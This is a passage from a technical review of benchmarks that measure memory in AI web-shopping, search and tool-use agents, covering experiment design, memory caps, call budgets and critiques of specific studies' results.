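He, Wang and colleagues also tested whether better memory would help. They took agents that had the full history and gave them the correct results of all earlier stages, with short summaries of how to reach them. Shopping success rose by only 1.6 points from 1%, and search success by 5 points from 6%. On a set of mathematics problems, the gain was 16 points. For these agents, the shopping tasks are barely "memory improvable" in Tao and colleagues' sense. The tasks may well require memory, but a low score on them is poor evidence that the agent failed for lack of it.

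The search results look more favourable to memory systems. When He, Wang and colleagues repeated some of the tests with the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6, it answered 6% of the final questions with the full history and 35% with MemoRAG. However, they did not test an agent without memory. The last prompt in each search task repeats the original question in full, so an agent that had forgotten every earlier stage could start again from there. The filter removed questions that one model could answer in this way, but a stronger model might answer many of the others.

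Starting again might even be an advantage, because the agent wouldn't carry over a wrong first guess. One question describes a scientist through a long list of clues, and its first stage asks only for someone whose bachelor's degree came from a different university than their later degrees. GPT-5-mini answered Barack Obama. It remembered this guess, looked into whether Obama had named a location and attended a learned society's convention, and gave Obama as its final answer with 95% confidence.

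### Chores and price comparisons

WebChoreArena keeps each task in one session but gives the agent more to keep track of. Its 532 tasks use the same websites and actions as WebArena. *ColorBrowserAgent* (2026) points out that this lets researchers compare agents directly across the two benchmarks. Some tasks require the agent to collect a large amount of information from the pages it visits, while others require it to carry information from one page to another or do calculations. In one task, the agent has to find the three most-reviewed home audio products that cost between $1,000 and $9,999.

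Yang, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *WebDART*, report that agents running on GPT-4o completed 46.6% of WebArena tasks but only 8.0% of these chores. The most recent scores available use GPT-5 and cover four sites:

| Agent with GPT-5 | Success rate |
|---|---|
| BrowserGym's standard agent | 21.2% |
| AgentOccam | 21.6% |
| Agent Workflow Memory (AWM) | 22.4% |
| WebDART | 31.2% |

These date from October 2025, and newer models have probably passed them.

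AWM's stored workflows made little difference, which is unsurprising because the difficulty lies in keeping track of the current task. WebDART addresses this by splitting each chore into three steps. The first visits pages that might matter while the software keeps a full record. The second selects the relevant pages and copies the details of each product or post into a file, and the third runs code on the file to filter, count and rank. The file works as within-task memory, and the code does comparisons that the model might otherwise get wrong. WebDART's nine-point lead over AWM could come from the file, the code or the division of the work.

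WebDART also looks for ways to avoid the memory-heavy part of a task. Suppose the task is to add up the comments on a forum's 30 most-commented posts. An agent could read every page of the forum and keep a running list, which may be what the task's author had in mind. But if the forum has a button that sorts posts by number of comments, the agent can use it and read only the first 30. Letting WebDART change its plan when it found such controls raised its success rate on WebChoreArena's shopping tasks by up to 7.7 points and saved 14.7 steps on average.

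*WebMall* (Peeters, Steiner and colleagues, 2025) makes this harder by spreading the products over four simulated electronics shops with different layouts, so no single shop can sort all the offers. One of its 91 tasks is to find the cheapest Samsung Galaxy S24 Plus, much like the problem of the three pairs of sneakers. In the revised 2026 version, Peeters and colleagues ran two models with and without a scratchpad for saving offers and their addresses. The table gives completion rates for agents that read each page as text.

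| Task group | GPT-5.4, no scratchpad | GPT-5.4, scratchpad | Qwen 3.6 Plus, no scratchpad | Qwen 3.6 Plus, scratchpad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specific products | 69.3% | 65.2% | 51.5% | 68.9% |
| Cheapest product | 54.4% | 63.3% | 54.4% | 54.4% |
| Vague requests | 64.4% | 54.7% | 38.3% | 43.9% |
| Cart and checkout | 100% | 100% | 78.6% | 85.7% |
| Search through to purchase | 62.5% | 75.0% | 75.0% | 75.0% |

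The scratchpad helped GPT-5.4 find the cheapest product, as expected, but made it worse at finding specific products and handling vague requests. For Qwen, the pattern is almost the reverse. Peeters and colleagues think Qwen benefits because it visits more pages before finding the right one. That is plausible for particular tasks, though Qwen took only about two more steps than GPT-5.4 over the whole benchmark. Chance may also explain some of the differences, since GPT-5.4's 12.5-point gain in the last group is just one purchase out of eight.

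The scratchpad raised the average cost of a task from $0.40 to $0.56 with GPT-5.4 and from $0.09 to $0.12 with Qwen.

Comparing four shops may still require memory. The agents without a scratchpad could keep prices in their earlier thoughts, so *WebMall* measures how much a scratchpad helps agents that already have another place to keep notes.

### Supplying the history and taking it away

Rathi, Yadav and Singh (2026) test each task in *DolphinBench* for both conditions that a memory benchmark has to meet. The benchmark, from September 2026, uses simulated apps for work and errands instead of live websites. It has three fictional users: the head of a start-up, an infrastructure engineer and a product manager. Each has sent an AI agent thousands of messages over several years, about 500,000 tokens in all. The agent processes this history and then attempts 200 tasks per user.

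The head of the start-up mentions in an early message that they still get Blue Bottle coffee when they're out early enough. Much later, they ask for a small latte for pickup and remark that they're out early. The agent passes if it places the order at Blue Bottle. The request doesn't ask what the user's favourite café is, so the agent also has to realise that there is something to remember. In a question-and-answer test of memory, the agent can usually tell this from the question.

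Before accepting a task, Rathi and colleagues ran it four times with the model GPT-5.6-Luna. In two runs, they gave the model the original messages containing the necessary information, and it had to pass every check. In the other two, they withheld those messages, and it had to fail. The task, tools and app records stayed the same. They also inspected the runs to make sure the failures came from missing information rather than a broken tool.

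The two successful runs rule out impossible tasks and wrong answer keys, which are a real problem in this field. Rathi and colleagues cite an audit of LoCoMo, an older memory benchmark, that found wrong answers for 99 of 1,540 questions. The two failed runs rule out tasks that the model can easily complete from its training, the wording of the request or the current app records. They also rule out scoring lenient enough to pass an uninformed attempt. Many WebVoyager tasks would fail this half of the check.

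Two runs aren't enough to exclude every lucky guess. If a model can complete a task without the history with probability p, and the runs are independent, it fails both times with probability

(1 − p)²

A task that the model can guess 90% of the time passes the check only 1% of the time, but one that it can guess 30% of the time passes 49% of the time. The check also tests only GPT-5.6-Luna, and another model might guess better.

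The best agent, GPT-5.6-Luna with the memory system Mem0, completed 70.67% of the 600 tasks. Luna had passed all of these tasks twice when given the relevant messages, so the 176 failures probably have more to do with memory than with task difficulty. The agent may have failed to save the information, failed to retrieve it, or never searched for it. MemoryArena's low scores can't be attributed to memory as clearly.

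The diagnosis is less certain for other models. MiniMax M3 completed 47.83% of the tasks with Mem0, but Rathi and colleagues didn't check whether it could complete them all when given the right messages.

The 70.67% is weaker evidence about which memory system to buy. Rathi and colleagues work at Mem0, and two rival systems, Hindsight and Honcho, came within about two points of that score with the same model. With its built-in memory, the agent scored 65.67% at a total cost of $61, compared with $96 with Mem0. With Claude Sonnet 5, Honcho scored 35.83% and Mem0 scored 32.33%.

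### What one memory does for one question

Researchers can also supply and withhold a single memory. *What Is This Memory Useful For?*, from November 2026, does this with 60 recorded page visits, 40 from web tasks and 20 from business software. The visits come from the agent runs collected for *LongMemEval-V2*. A language model, gpt-oss-120b, answered the same question with and without one of these visits in its prompt. Both prompts also contained the same four unrelated visits, so that the comparison wasn't between a full prompt and an empty one. The usefulness of memory m for task t is

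ΔU(m, t) = reward with m − reward without m

where a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0.

The study compared two kinds of question for each memory. The first kind had a correct answer that appeared in the page visit and in at most eight of the stored visits overall. The matched controls were questions of the same type whose answers this screening did not find in that visit. Adding the memory raised accuracy from 11.5% to 46.0% on the first kind and by about 3 points on the controls. Averaged over the 60 memories, the gain on the first kind was 33 points larger than the gain on the controls (95% interval 21 to 46). With a second model, the difference was 60 points.

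Unsurprisingly, a page with the answer on it helps, and the study treats this result mainly as a check that the method works. Its other findings are more useful for designing tasks.

Only 165 of the 1,889 stored page visits contained the answer to any of the 75 questions that passed the screening, and 119 of those 165 answered just one. When the researchers paired memories with questions on the same general subject without checking for an answer, the model failed both with and without the memory in about 80% of cases. A benchmark that picks its later tasks at random will therefore often show no benefit from memory, even if the stored memories are good. This is a strong argument for choosing the fact first and writing the task around it, as Rathi and colleagues do.

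Shortening the memories removed most of their value. The original page visits averaged 9,228 tokens, while the summaries averaged 323. On the same set of questions, the originals raised scores by 32 points more on questions they could answer than on controls. This difference was 6 points for summaries and −5 for structured notes, neither clearly different from zero. The model wrote the summaries without being given the later question and often left out the answer. When a shortened version still contained the answer, it usually helped about as much as the original. A note such as "first pair: 74 dollars" would therefore be fine for comparing sneakers, but only because its author knew that the price would matter.

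Even with the answer in its prompt, the model got 54% of the questions wrong. This is another reason to check that an agent can succeed when it has the information, since a benchmark would otherwise count these failures as memory failures.

The study covers single answers to factual questions, so it doesn't show what a memory does for an agent that has to act on a website. The same method showed no measurable effect of memories on two sets of programming tasks.

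### When the whole history fits in the context window

The main difficulty with this approach is that whether a task requires memory depends on what the agent can already see, as the recall-distance theorem implies. MemoryArena's shopping tasks average 41,500 tokens and its search tasks 122,400. Even the user messages in *DolphinBench*, at about 500,000 tokens, would fit in the largest context windows of 2025, though the agent's replies and tool results also take up room. A benchmark that requires a memory store for one model may therefore not require one for a later model with a larger context window.

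In MemoryArena's shopping tasks, GPT-5-mini chose 58% of the items correctly with the full history and 45% with the memory system Mem0, so the context saturation gap on this measure is −13 points. A developer could reasonably conclude that the agent needs its history but not a memory system.

The designers can reply that an agent may have the history in view and still fail to use it. He, Wang and colleagues treat the full history as one kind of memory, and giving it to agents wasn't enough to solve their tasks. In their group travel tasks, each new traveller's wishes can depend on plans made for earlier ones, such as a hotel rated higher than Rebecca's. Agents with the full history satisfied 48% of the wishes with the shortest chains of dependence and 15% of those with the longest, even though nothing was missing from the prompt.

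That is a good reply to anyone who thinks a large context window makes these tasks easy. But longer chains also change what the benchmark measures, because they require more reasoning as well as more recall. He, Wang and colleagues attribute the decline to the difficulty of reasoning over a growing record. If an agent fails even with the full record in its context, a better memory store alone is unlikely to fix the problem.

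Designers can also make the history longer. Rathi and colleagues plan to add histories that exceed the models' context windows, which will make some kind of selection necessary again, at least until context windows grow large enough to hold them. They also require every result to include its total cost and typical response time, because an agent that rereads years of messages for each request could score well and still be too slow and expensive to use.

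The other reply is that real work comes in separate sessions. Someone who buys a television in March and a wall mount in June will probably not do both in one conversation, so it is realistic for MemoryArena to end the session after each purchase. I think this is the designers' best answer, but it is also a partial concession, because removing the record of earlier sessions is itself a memory limit, similar to the one Yang, Zhou and colleagues proposed in their survey of agent memory. The difference is that MemoryArena removes the record where a customer would stop shopping, instead of after a number of steps the experimenter picked.

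A claim that a task can't be done without memory should therefore specify the model and the information available to it. The check in *DolphinBench* makes this practical because researchers can repeat it for each new model. They would run each task without the relevant history and set aside any that the model still completes.

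## Does performance follow memory capacity?

The check in *DolphinBench* withholds a fact completely, whereas an experimenter can tighten a memory limit gradually. The limit is informative only if scores change with it in an interpretable way. Intuitively, a task that needs memory should get harder as the limit tightens, and a good memory store should help most under the tightest limit, where the agent has lost the most history.

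Few experiments have varied the limit, and most of those did not use websites. Their results fit the prediction only in part.

### Tool use with 16,000 to 128,000 tokens

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested the widest range of memory limits, in *EvoMemBench*. Their agent calls functions instead of browsing the web. The functions manage files, control a vehicle, trade shares or book travel, with 50 tasks of each type. The researchers rewrote the tasks so that later requests depend on earlier ones. For example, one original request tells the agent to create a folder called "temp" and move a report into it. In the new version, the agent creates the folder in one turn, and the user then asks it to move the report into "the directory you created".

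When a prompt exceeded the token limit, the software cut the earliest history but kept the current request and anything the memory module supplied. The researchers ran DeepSeek-V3.2 without a memory module and with each of 15 modules. The best module raised the success rate by 14.5 points with a limit of 16,000 tokens (16K), 14.0 at 32K, 7.8 at 64K and 8.5 at 128K. At 128K, six modules did worse than no module, two of them by only one task in 200. Wang and colleagues conclude that memory helps more when context is scarce, because it can make up for missing history.

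The 7.8 is unreliable. In the published results, the success rates for vehicle tasks at 64K are identical to the partial-progress scores for file tasks in 17 of 18 rows. They also can't be success rates on 50 tasks, which would be multiples of 2%. Leaving out the vehicle tasks at every limit gives these averages over the other three types:

| | 16K | 32K | 64K | 128K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate without a module | 25.3% | 34.0% | 36.0% | 38.0% |
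| Gain with the best module at that limit | 12.0 | 14.7 | 8.7 | 8.0 |
| Gain with ReasoningBank | 12.0 | 14.7 | 2.0 | 8.0 |
| Average gain over all 15 modules | 4.2 | 3.7 | 4.0 | 1.2 |

The second row still shows larger gains under tighter limits, but it reports the best of 15 modules at each limit, so some of the gain is luck. ReasoningBank, the best module at three of the four limits, gained only two points at 64K. The average gain stays at about four points up to 64K and shrinks only at 128K. It is a better guide for anyone choosing a module before seeing the results.

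A bigger problem with the explanation is that the 16K limit seems to have removed very little for three of the four task types. The agent without a module used about 82,000 tokens per file task, summed over all its steps, and this hardly changed when the limit doubled to 32K. On vehicle and travel tasks, its token use fell slightly. If the 16K limit had been cutting much history, doubling it should have increased token use.

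In share trading, by contrast, token use more than tripled, from 54,000 to 184,000, and the success rate rose from 8% to 40%. Two other models, GPT-5-mini and Gemini 3 Flash, gained 42 and 52 percentage points on the same tasks. So capacity mattered a great deal for trading, but between 16K and 32K the success rate on the other task types changed by no more than six points.

At 16K, ReasoningBank gained 8 points on trading, 10 on files, 18 on travel and 22 on vehicles. If it worked by replacing lost history, it should have helped most with trading. Its short lessons may be useful advice whether or not the agent has forgotten anything, which would make much of the gain a memory bias in the sense defined earlier. ReasoningBank also doubled the agent's token use. A-MEM, which stores linked notes about past interactions, fits the prediction much better. It gained 26 points on trading, 10 on vehicles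 and nothing on files or travel.

An experimenter who caps memory should report how much history the cap removed from each task, because a cap of 16,000 tokens does not limit an agent whose prompts average 6,000. *EvoMemBench* gives no recall distances, so readers cannot tell which caps were low enough to force an agent to rely on its memory store.

### Shopping with and without a history

*TIDE* includes a more direct test on WebShop. It compares an agent that can see everything it has done in the current task with the same agent restricted to the request and the current page. The comparison uses a score that rewards speed as well as success. Let P_t be the share of tasks that the agent has completed within t turns, and let t_max be the number of turns in the test. The area under the curve of P_t is

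AUV = (1 / t_max) × Σ (P_t + P_{t+1}) / 2, summed from t = 0 to t_max − 1

(the letters stand for "area under variation"). WebShop runs are scored over 15 turns. If an agent buys the right sneakers at turn 5, that task contributes 10.5 / 15 = 0.70. If it buys them at turn 10, the task contributes 5.5 / 15 = 0.37, and if it never does, the contribution is 0. The Memory Index is then

MI = AUV with the full history − AUV without it

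A positive index means that the history helped the agent finish more tasks, finish them sooner, or both.

For comparison, *TIDE* also uses FrozenLake, a puzzle in which the agent moves across a grid to a target while avoiding holes. The agent sees the whole map after every move, so it has nothing to remember. The table gives results, multiplied by 100, for five of the 17 models.

| Model | WebShop AUV | WebShop MI | FrozenLake AUV | FrozenLake MI |
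|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 27.1 | 26.1 | 75.0 | 1.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.8 | 24.0 | 73.1 | 3.8 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 17.6 | 16.6 | 34.7 | −1.4 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 14.3 | 13.4 | 48.8 | −21.9 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 9.6 | 7.6 | 46.1 | 3.3 |

All 17 models had a positive index on WebShop, ranging from 3.0 to 26.1. On FrozenLake, seven models had a negative index. Most of the FrozenLake values are small enough to be noise in a test of 100 puzzles, but Phi-4-reasoning's loss of 21.9 points is too large to be noise.

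The contrast makes sense, since shopping hides information that the puzzle shows. But the WebShop values are suspiciously large. Without its history, Gemini 2.5 Pro had an AUV of 27.1 − 26.1 = 1.0, so it must have made very few correct purchases, unless nearly all of them came in the last turns. Yet the WebShop imitation agent from 2022, which also kept no history, succeeded 29.1% of the time, so agents evidently need a history less on WebShop than Gemini's result suggests.

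The prompt may be part of the reason. It tells the agent to click on a size and then a colour before buying, and to buy the first product it sees if it has fewer than three actions left. An agent without a history has no record of how many actions it has used. Unless the page marks its choices, it also has no record of having clicked on a size, so it could keep clicking until the run ends. The imitation agent's choices were partly random, which let it escape such loops.

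If this is right, the index on WebShop largely measures the value of knowing what the agent has just done. This kind of memory is a different ability from comparing the prices of three pairs of sneakers. *TIDE* measures the share of actions that immediately repeat an earlier cycle, but reports it only for agents with their history. One of these agents, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, still spent 36.7% of its WebShop actions in such loops. The same measure for agents without a history would show how much of the index comes from avoiding repetition.

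A further experiment varied how many of the most recent turns the software kept. Performance improved mainly over the first five turns kept and then levelled off. This is close to the curve that a capacity limit is supposed to produce, but the paper doesn't name the tasks used, so the result can't be assumed to apply to shopping. The tasks also affect how to interpret the result, because five turns are a third of a 15-turn WebShop run but only a twelfth of the 60 turns allowed for household tasks.

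The household tasks provide some indirect evidence about longer distances. In successful runs, agents had usually seen an object only a few steps before they used it, while failed runs included many long gaps. *TIDE* interprets this as a failure to use information from far back. Failure could also cause the long gaps, because an agent that is failing for another reason wanders for longer before it picks anything up.

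### The same cap, different contents

Two studies from late 2026 cap the stored history on WebShop and compare ways of filling the space. Guo and colleagues ran 200 shopping tasks with Qwen3.6-27B. Their own method, MemCredit, trains a small program on the replayed decisions described at the start of this reference to predict how much a stored item would help with the next action. MemCredit then adds the items with the highest predicted benefit per token and stops when nothing left seems worth adding, even if there is room. The scores below include partial credit.

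| Stored history | Tokens per decision | Score (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Most recent steps | 490 | 32.8 |
| Full history, cut to fit | 599 | 35.6 |
| Keyword retrieval (BM25) | 597 | 40.7 |
| Retrieval by similar meaning | 597 | 45.1 |
| MemArbiter | 428 | 58.6 |
| MemCredit | 152 | 61.2 |

Three methods used almost the same number of tokens, yet their scores differ by up to ten points, and the best method used the fewest. The number of tokens is therefore a poor measure of how much useful memory an agent has. Guo and colleagues report no WebShop score for an agent with no stored history, so we can't tell whether MemCredit did well by supplying valuable facts or mostly by leaving out material that got in the way.

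On the household tasks in ALFWorld, raising the memory cap from 500 to 750 tokens increased the share of 134 tasks completed by the agent with keyword retrieval from 65.7% to 81.3%. With MemCredit, the share rose only from 86.6% to 90.3%, which could be mostly luck, since repeated runs of the same agent differed by up to three points. An agent that selects badly needs more room before the right item gets in. An agent that relies on its memory may therefore show little or no improvement as the cap rises, because it may already have everything it needs at the lowest cap tested.

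The other study, Zong, Piao and colleagues (2026), in *MemPrice*, allows up to 8,000 tokens of history. On a live website, a single page visit of median length would nearly fill that. Their system can keep each item as full text, a summary, an abstract or a few keywords, or delete it. It chooses the combination that maximises

Σ (u_i − λ s_i / B), with Σ s_i ≤ B

where u_i is a language model's estimate of how useful that version of item i will be, s_i is its length in tokens and B is the cap. The price λ goes up when the agent has been using more than a target share of the cap, which was 80% in the main tests.

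For example, suppose the full page for the first pair of sneakers takes 4,000 tokens and has an estimated usefulness of 0.9, while a 400-token summary with the price has 0.8. At λ = 0, the system keeps the full page. At λ = 0.4, the page scores 0.9 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.70 and the summary scores 0.8 − 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.78, so the system keeps the summary, which leaves more space for the other two pairs.

These are the WebShop success rates, averaged over three runs:

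| Stored history | GLM-5.3-Flash | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Qwen3.8-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| One running summary | 40.8% | 43.1% | 43.5% |
| Most recent steps | 43.6% | 45.8% | 46.2% |
| ZipAct (a compact record of goal, situation and constraints) | 49.6% | 52.0% | 50.8% |
| MemPrice | 53.1% | 55.8% | 55.1% |

With each model, the best and worst methods are about 12 points apart under the same cap. Most of MemPrice's advantage seems to depend on the shorter versions. When Zong and colleagues limited it to either keeping the full text or deleting it, its success rate with GLM-5.3-Flash dropped to 45.1%, not much higher than the rate for keeping the most recent steps.

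The amount of memory in use made less difference. Changing the target share moved the agent's memory use between 59% and 88% of the allowance, averaged over four benchmarks. Success on WebShop stayed between 51.4% and 53.1%, a range not much wider than the standard deviation between runs.

That isn't the same as changing the cap. Zong and colleagues set four caps for each benchmark, but they report WebShop results only for 8,000 tokens, and those results don't include an agent with no stored history or one with all of it. The missing experiment would run one of these systems on WebShop with caps from zero up to the full history, and compare it at each cap with an agent that keeps only its most recent steps.

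### When a larger memory does worse

Agents sometimes perform worse with more memory. Backlund and Petersson (2025), in *Vending-Bench*, had language models run a simulated vending machine for up to 2,000 messages. The agent starts with $500, orders stock by email, sets prices and pays a fee of $2 a day. In the standard version, it sees the latest 30,000 tokens of its history. With GPT-4o mini, they also tried 10,000 and 60,000 tokens, and the agent did worse with the larger memories.

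A possible reason is that a longer history distracts the model. It contains more old stock levels, old prices and orders that have already arrived, and the model has to pick out the information that still applies. If so, an agent may do better under a tight limit even on a task that requires memory, because the limit removes more outdated information than useful information.

The vending machine results are weak evidence for this, however. Each setting had only five runs, and they varied enormously. Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with $2,218 on average but sold nothing in its worst run. GPT-4o mini averaged $582 in the standard version, only $82 more than it started with, so there was little success for a different memory size to affect. These models are also old now.

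The limit didn't cover all of the agent's memory, either. The agent could also write to a scratchpad and two databases of unlimited size. A smaller window might have pushed it to use them more, but an agent that has these tools won't necessarily use them well. Claude wrote a long summary every day and never reread any of them. Backlund and Petersson found no clear link between the models' breakdowns and when the context filled up.

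An experimenter can test for distraction by adding irrelevant pages back to the prompt. In the sneaker example, this would mean keeping the five-step window and padding it with older pages that contain no prices. If the agent then does as badly as it did with the long history, the short window had been helping by leaving out distracting pages. A useful second version would add old pages with outdated prices, which could mislead the agent as well as lengthen the prompt.

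Another result that seems to show memory distracting the agent may come from how Wang and colleagues sorted their tasks. They tested knowledge carried over from earlier tasks and found that memory hurt on easy material, where the agent scored 52.1% without memory and 50.0% with the best module. On hard material, memory raised the score from 0.0% to as much as 13.0%. They suggest that memory adds irrelevant material when the agent already has enough information.

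But they had labelled the material easy or hard by the score of DeepSeek-V3.2 without memory, which was also the baseline. If the labels came from the run they report, luck raised the baseline's score on the easy material and lowered it on the hard material, so a second run without memory would probably have shown a smaller gap between the two. Labelling the material by a separate run, or by a different model's scores, would remove this bias.

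### When a drop isn't lost memory

A drop in score under a memory limit is just as easy to misread. Software that cuts the oldest text first can delete the rules for formatting an action or the description of a tool, and the agent will then fail for reasons unrelated to memory. The limit can also leave too little room for other parts of the agent, such as its planning, as may have happened to the phone agent in *MemGUI-Bench*.

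The remedy is to keep instructions outside the limit. Zong and colleagues exclude the goal, the current page, the system instructions and the tool descriptions from their 8,000-token limit. After an experiment, a researcher can restore only the missing instructions and repeat the failed tasks. If the agent then succeeds, the lost history did not cause the failures.

This needs care when a user adds a condition partway through. If the customer says in the third message that the sneakers mustn't be leather, that is an instruction, but it is also something a good memory should retain. Restoring it would hide a memory failure.

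Poor summarising is a second possibility, and there is more evidence for it. *TIDE* tested four small models in five environments, replacing the history with each model's own summary. The AUV fell in 19 of the 20 combinations, for example from 38.3 to 25.5 for Qwen3-4B-Instruct on household tasks. The paper concludes that accumulated memory is still a burden after it has been summarised. A simpler explanation is that the summaries left out things the agent needed, since a shorter history should have helped if length had been the main problem.

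Larger models show the same pattern more weakly. In *MemPrice*, with all three models, keeping a running summary scored nearly three points lower than keeping the most recent steps. In *EvoMemBench*, the two methods that compress the current task's history, MemAgent and MemoBrain, scored 26.0% and 25.0% at 16K, against 28.5% with no module. These differences are small, but the compressed history scored lower in every case.

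To find out whether a failure came from a bad summary or too small a memory cap, the experimenter can have software write a summary of the same length that is guaranteed to contain the relevant facts, such as the three sneaker prices. If the agent then succeeds, the cap was large enough and the summariser caused the earlier failure. The experimenter could instead search the existing summaries for "74 dollars" and compare the runs that kept the price with those that lost it, which takes less work but is less conclusive.

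The prompt's format can affect performance too. Models that work as agents are usually trained on long exchanges in which they can see their own earlier turns. The instructions in *TIDE* include a worked example with several turns. An agent without a history gets a single page and has to continue a task partway through. It might do worse because the prompt looks unfamiliar, apart from any effect of the missing information.

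To control for format, the experimenter puts the whole history into one message, laid out as the limited agent would receive it, and runs the task again. Because nothing has been removed, any drop in performance from the ordinary prompt is due to the layout. It also helps to keep the usual sequence of turns and replace old pages with placeholders, as Lindenbauer and colleagues did with the output of programming tools.

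### Why history helps on WebShop and stored purchases can hurt

In *TIDE*, all 17 models did better on WebShop with their history than without it. In *Memory Tax*, every memory system lowered a small model's score on the same benchmark. Model size doesn't explain the difference, since Qwen3-4B-Instruct, which is about as small, had a Memory Index of 7.6 in *TIDE*.

The two studies removed different kinds of memory. *TIDE* removed the agents' record of their current purchase, including their searches and the options they had chosen. *Memory Tax* tested an agent with and without records and advice from earlier purchases. An agent shopping for black-and-blue sneakers can use the fact that the last pair it looked at was over budget. A record of finding a pillow cover for another customer is much less useful, particularly in a shop whose pages are simple and always work the same way, and it still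 takes up space in the prompt.

So an agent can need within-task memory on WebShop and still be better off without the cross-task memory that *Memory Tax* tested. But cross-task memory can help on other web tasks. Wang and colleagues also tested it on 170 questions from WebWalkerQA, which an agent answers by moving through the pages of real websites. DeepSeek-V3.2 answered 61.2% correctly without memory and between 64.7% and 75.3% with each of 13 memory modules. ReasoningBank scored highest and also used 19% fewer tokens than the agent without memory.

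The comparison used a single baseline score for all 13 modules, so an unusually low score could make every module look good. On another set of 100 search questions, the modules ranged from one point below the baseline to eight above it. Still, a 14-point gain with fewer tokens is hard to attribute to chance alone. Lessons about how to search and check an answer also plausibly carry over between questions better than a record of someone else's shopping does.

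If a single 8,000-token cap covers both memory of the current purchase and lessons from earlier ones, each stored lesson displaces some of the agent's recent steps. Cross-task memory might then hurt performance under a tight cap and improve it under a loose one, even if the quality of the lessons stays the same. Separate caps would prevent this, and running WebShop with each kind of memory on and off would show whether they help or hinder each other.

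## Can an agent look things up again instead of remembering?

A memory limit removes old pages from the agent's context window, but the pages are still on the website. An agent that has lost the price of the first pair of shoes can open the product page again, repeat its search or look in its shopping cart. If it then buys the right pair, it gets the same score as if it had remembered the price.

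In the earlier example, the agent had a five-step window, opened three product pages at steps 3, 6 and 9, and had to choose at step 14. If it can go straight to each page, it can reopen all three at steps 14, 15 and 16 and choose at step 17. The recall distances are then 4, 3 and 2, so every price fits in the window, but the agent makes three extra calls. If it has to return to the results page before each product, it sees the prices at steps 15, 17 and 19 and chooses at step 20. That takes six extra calls, and the first price has left the window again by then. But if the agent has put all three pairs in its cart, one call shows it everything.

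Some newer tools make it even easier for an agent to look things up again. *Web$hell* (2026) describes an interface that saves the pages an agent opens, so the agent can search or reread them without loading them again. *Branch-and-Browse* (2025) keeps a record for each web address and reloads it when the agent returns there. If an experimenter empties an agent's notes but leaves one of these tools running, only part of the agent's memory has been removed.

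### What programming agents do when their history disappears

The most direct measurements of this behaviour come from programming agents. In *The Hidden Costs of Forgetting*, Vallecillos-Ruiz, Bouzenia and colleagues (2026) gave two agents 100 software problems and deleted parts of their history as they worked. The deletions covered reasoning, tool output or whole turns, and ranged from a quarter to everything. In half of the settings, the agent kept its last two turns, and in the other half, the software deleted tool output before the agent had seen it.

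With the two-turn delay, the number of solved problems fell significantly in only 5 of 42 comparisons, but the agents took more turns in 21 of them. Success rates alone therefore seem to understate how much the agents need their history. When they lost tool output, the share of their file reads that repeated an earlier read rose to as much as 7.5 times its usual level.

Without the delay, the repeat rate reached 10.6 times its usual level. This is weaker evidence of forgetting, because those agents were reopening files whose contents they had never seen. Success also fell more often, in 19 of 42 comparisons.

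Each run could last 200 turns, so an agent usually had plenty left to look things up again. Vallecillos-Ruiz and colleagues didn't repeat the experiment with a lower limit, so it shows that agents replace lost history by looking again, but not how many problems they would have solved with fewer turns to do so.

Deleting history didn't reliably save money either. Model providers charge less for the opening part of a prompt when it exactly repeats the previous prompt, and changing an old turn loses that discount from that point on. When repeated text was priced at a tenth of the normal rate, deleting history was not cheaper than leaving it alone in any of the 42 delayed comparisons.

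Web agents may behave somewhat differently from coding agents, because a file in a software project opens quickly and changes only when someone edits it, whereas a product page can load slowly, show a new price or disappear.

### Making a second look expensive

A tool-call budget gives the agent a reason to remember, because each reopened page uses up a call. The experimenter can test this with four versions of the same agent, with memory on or off and a loose or tight budget. All four have the same short window. Here are some invented success rates:

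| Budget | Memory on | Memory off | Value of memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | 70% | 66% | 4 points |
| Tight | 62% | 41% | 21 points |

With a loose budget, memory looks almost useless. With a tight one, it is worth 21 points. The difference between the two effects is

(62 − 41) − (70 − 66) = 17

Reading the table by columns gives the same 17 points. Tightening the budget lowers the score of the agent without memory by 25 points and that of the agent with memory by 8, a difference of 17. This is the expected result if the agent without memory had been using extra calls to make up for its lack of memory.

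The experiment needs a fairly large number of tasks. If the four sets of results are independent and each covers n tasks, the standard error of the difference is about 0.95 / √n. With 100 tasks that is 9.5 percentage points, so a difference of 17 points could still be luck. With 300 tasks it is 5.5 points, and luck is unlikely to explain the same difference. Running all four versions on the same tasks usually lowers the standard error, because some tasks are hard for every version.

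A tight budget also cuts exploration, so even a reliable difference of 17 points doesn't show that the agent without memory failed because it forgot a price. Suppose this agent spends three calls reopening pages and then has none left to find the cheapest pair. Memory would have saved those calls, but the fact the agent lacked at the end was one it had never seen. If reduced exploration lowered both agents' scores equally, it wouldn't affect the 17-point difference. But the agent with memory may need less exploration because it knows from earlier tasks where the shop's filters are.

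One way to separate the two effects is to put the addresses of the three product pages in the request, which leaves little to explore. Another is to limit only repeat visits, but the software would then have to detect when a different page, such as the cart, contains the same information.

The experimenter should also try more than two budgets. If the tight budget is too small for any agent to finish the purchase, they all fail and memory again appears worthless. Each budget should count individual clicks and entries rather than steps, as the results for ASI's stored functions suggested.

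### What call budgets have been for

Yang and colleagues suggest limiting memory capacity to isolate memory's effect, and mention tool calls only as an operating cost. None of the studies in this section proposes a call budget for that purpose. The two-by-two experiment combines the memory limit with a call budget, which other researchers have used for different reasons.

Cost is the most common reason. *To Call or Not to Call* (2026) tests whether models search less when searching is expensive. A model has $10,000 to spend on searches while answering 500 questions, and the price of a search ranges from nothing to the entire $10,000. At $20, it can afford one search per question. The questions are separate, so the test doesn't involve remembering earlier pages.

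Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, study how to get better answers from a fixed number of calls. They limit calls rather than tokens because calls determine how much outside information an agent can reach, and because it is hard to set a sensible token budget in advance. Searches and page visits each have their own cap. These are their results for Gemini 2.5 Pro on BrowseComp:

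| Agent | Cap on each tool | Searches used | Page visits used | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 10 | 7.9 | 0.6 | 10.3% |
| Plain | 30 | 13.8 | 1.3 | 10.5% |
| Plain | 100 | 14.2 | 1.4 | 12.6% |
| Told how many calls remain | 10 | 8.5 | 1.1 | 12.8% |

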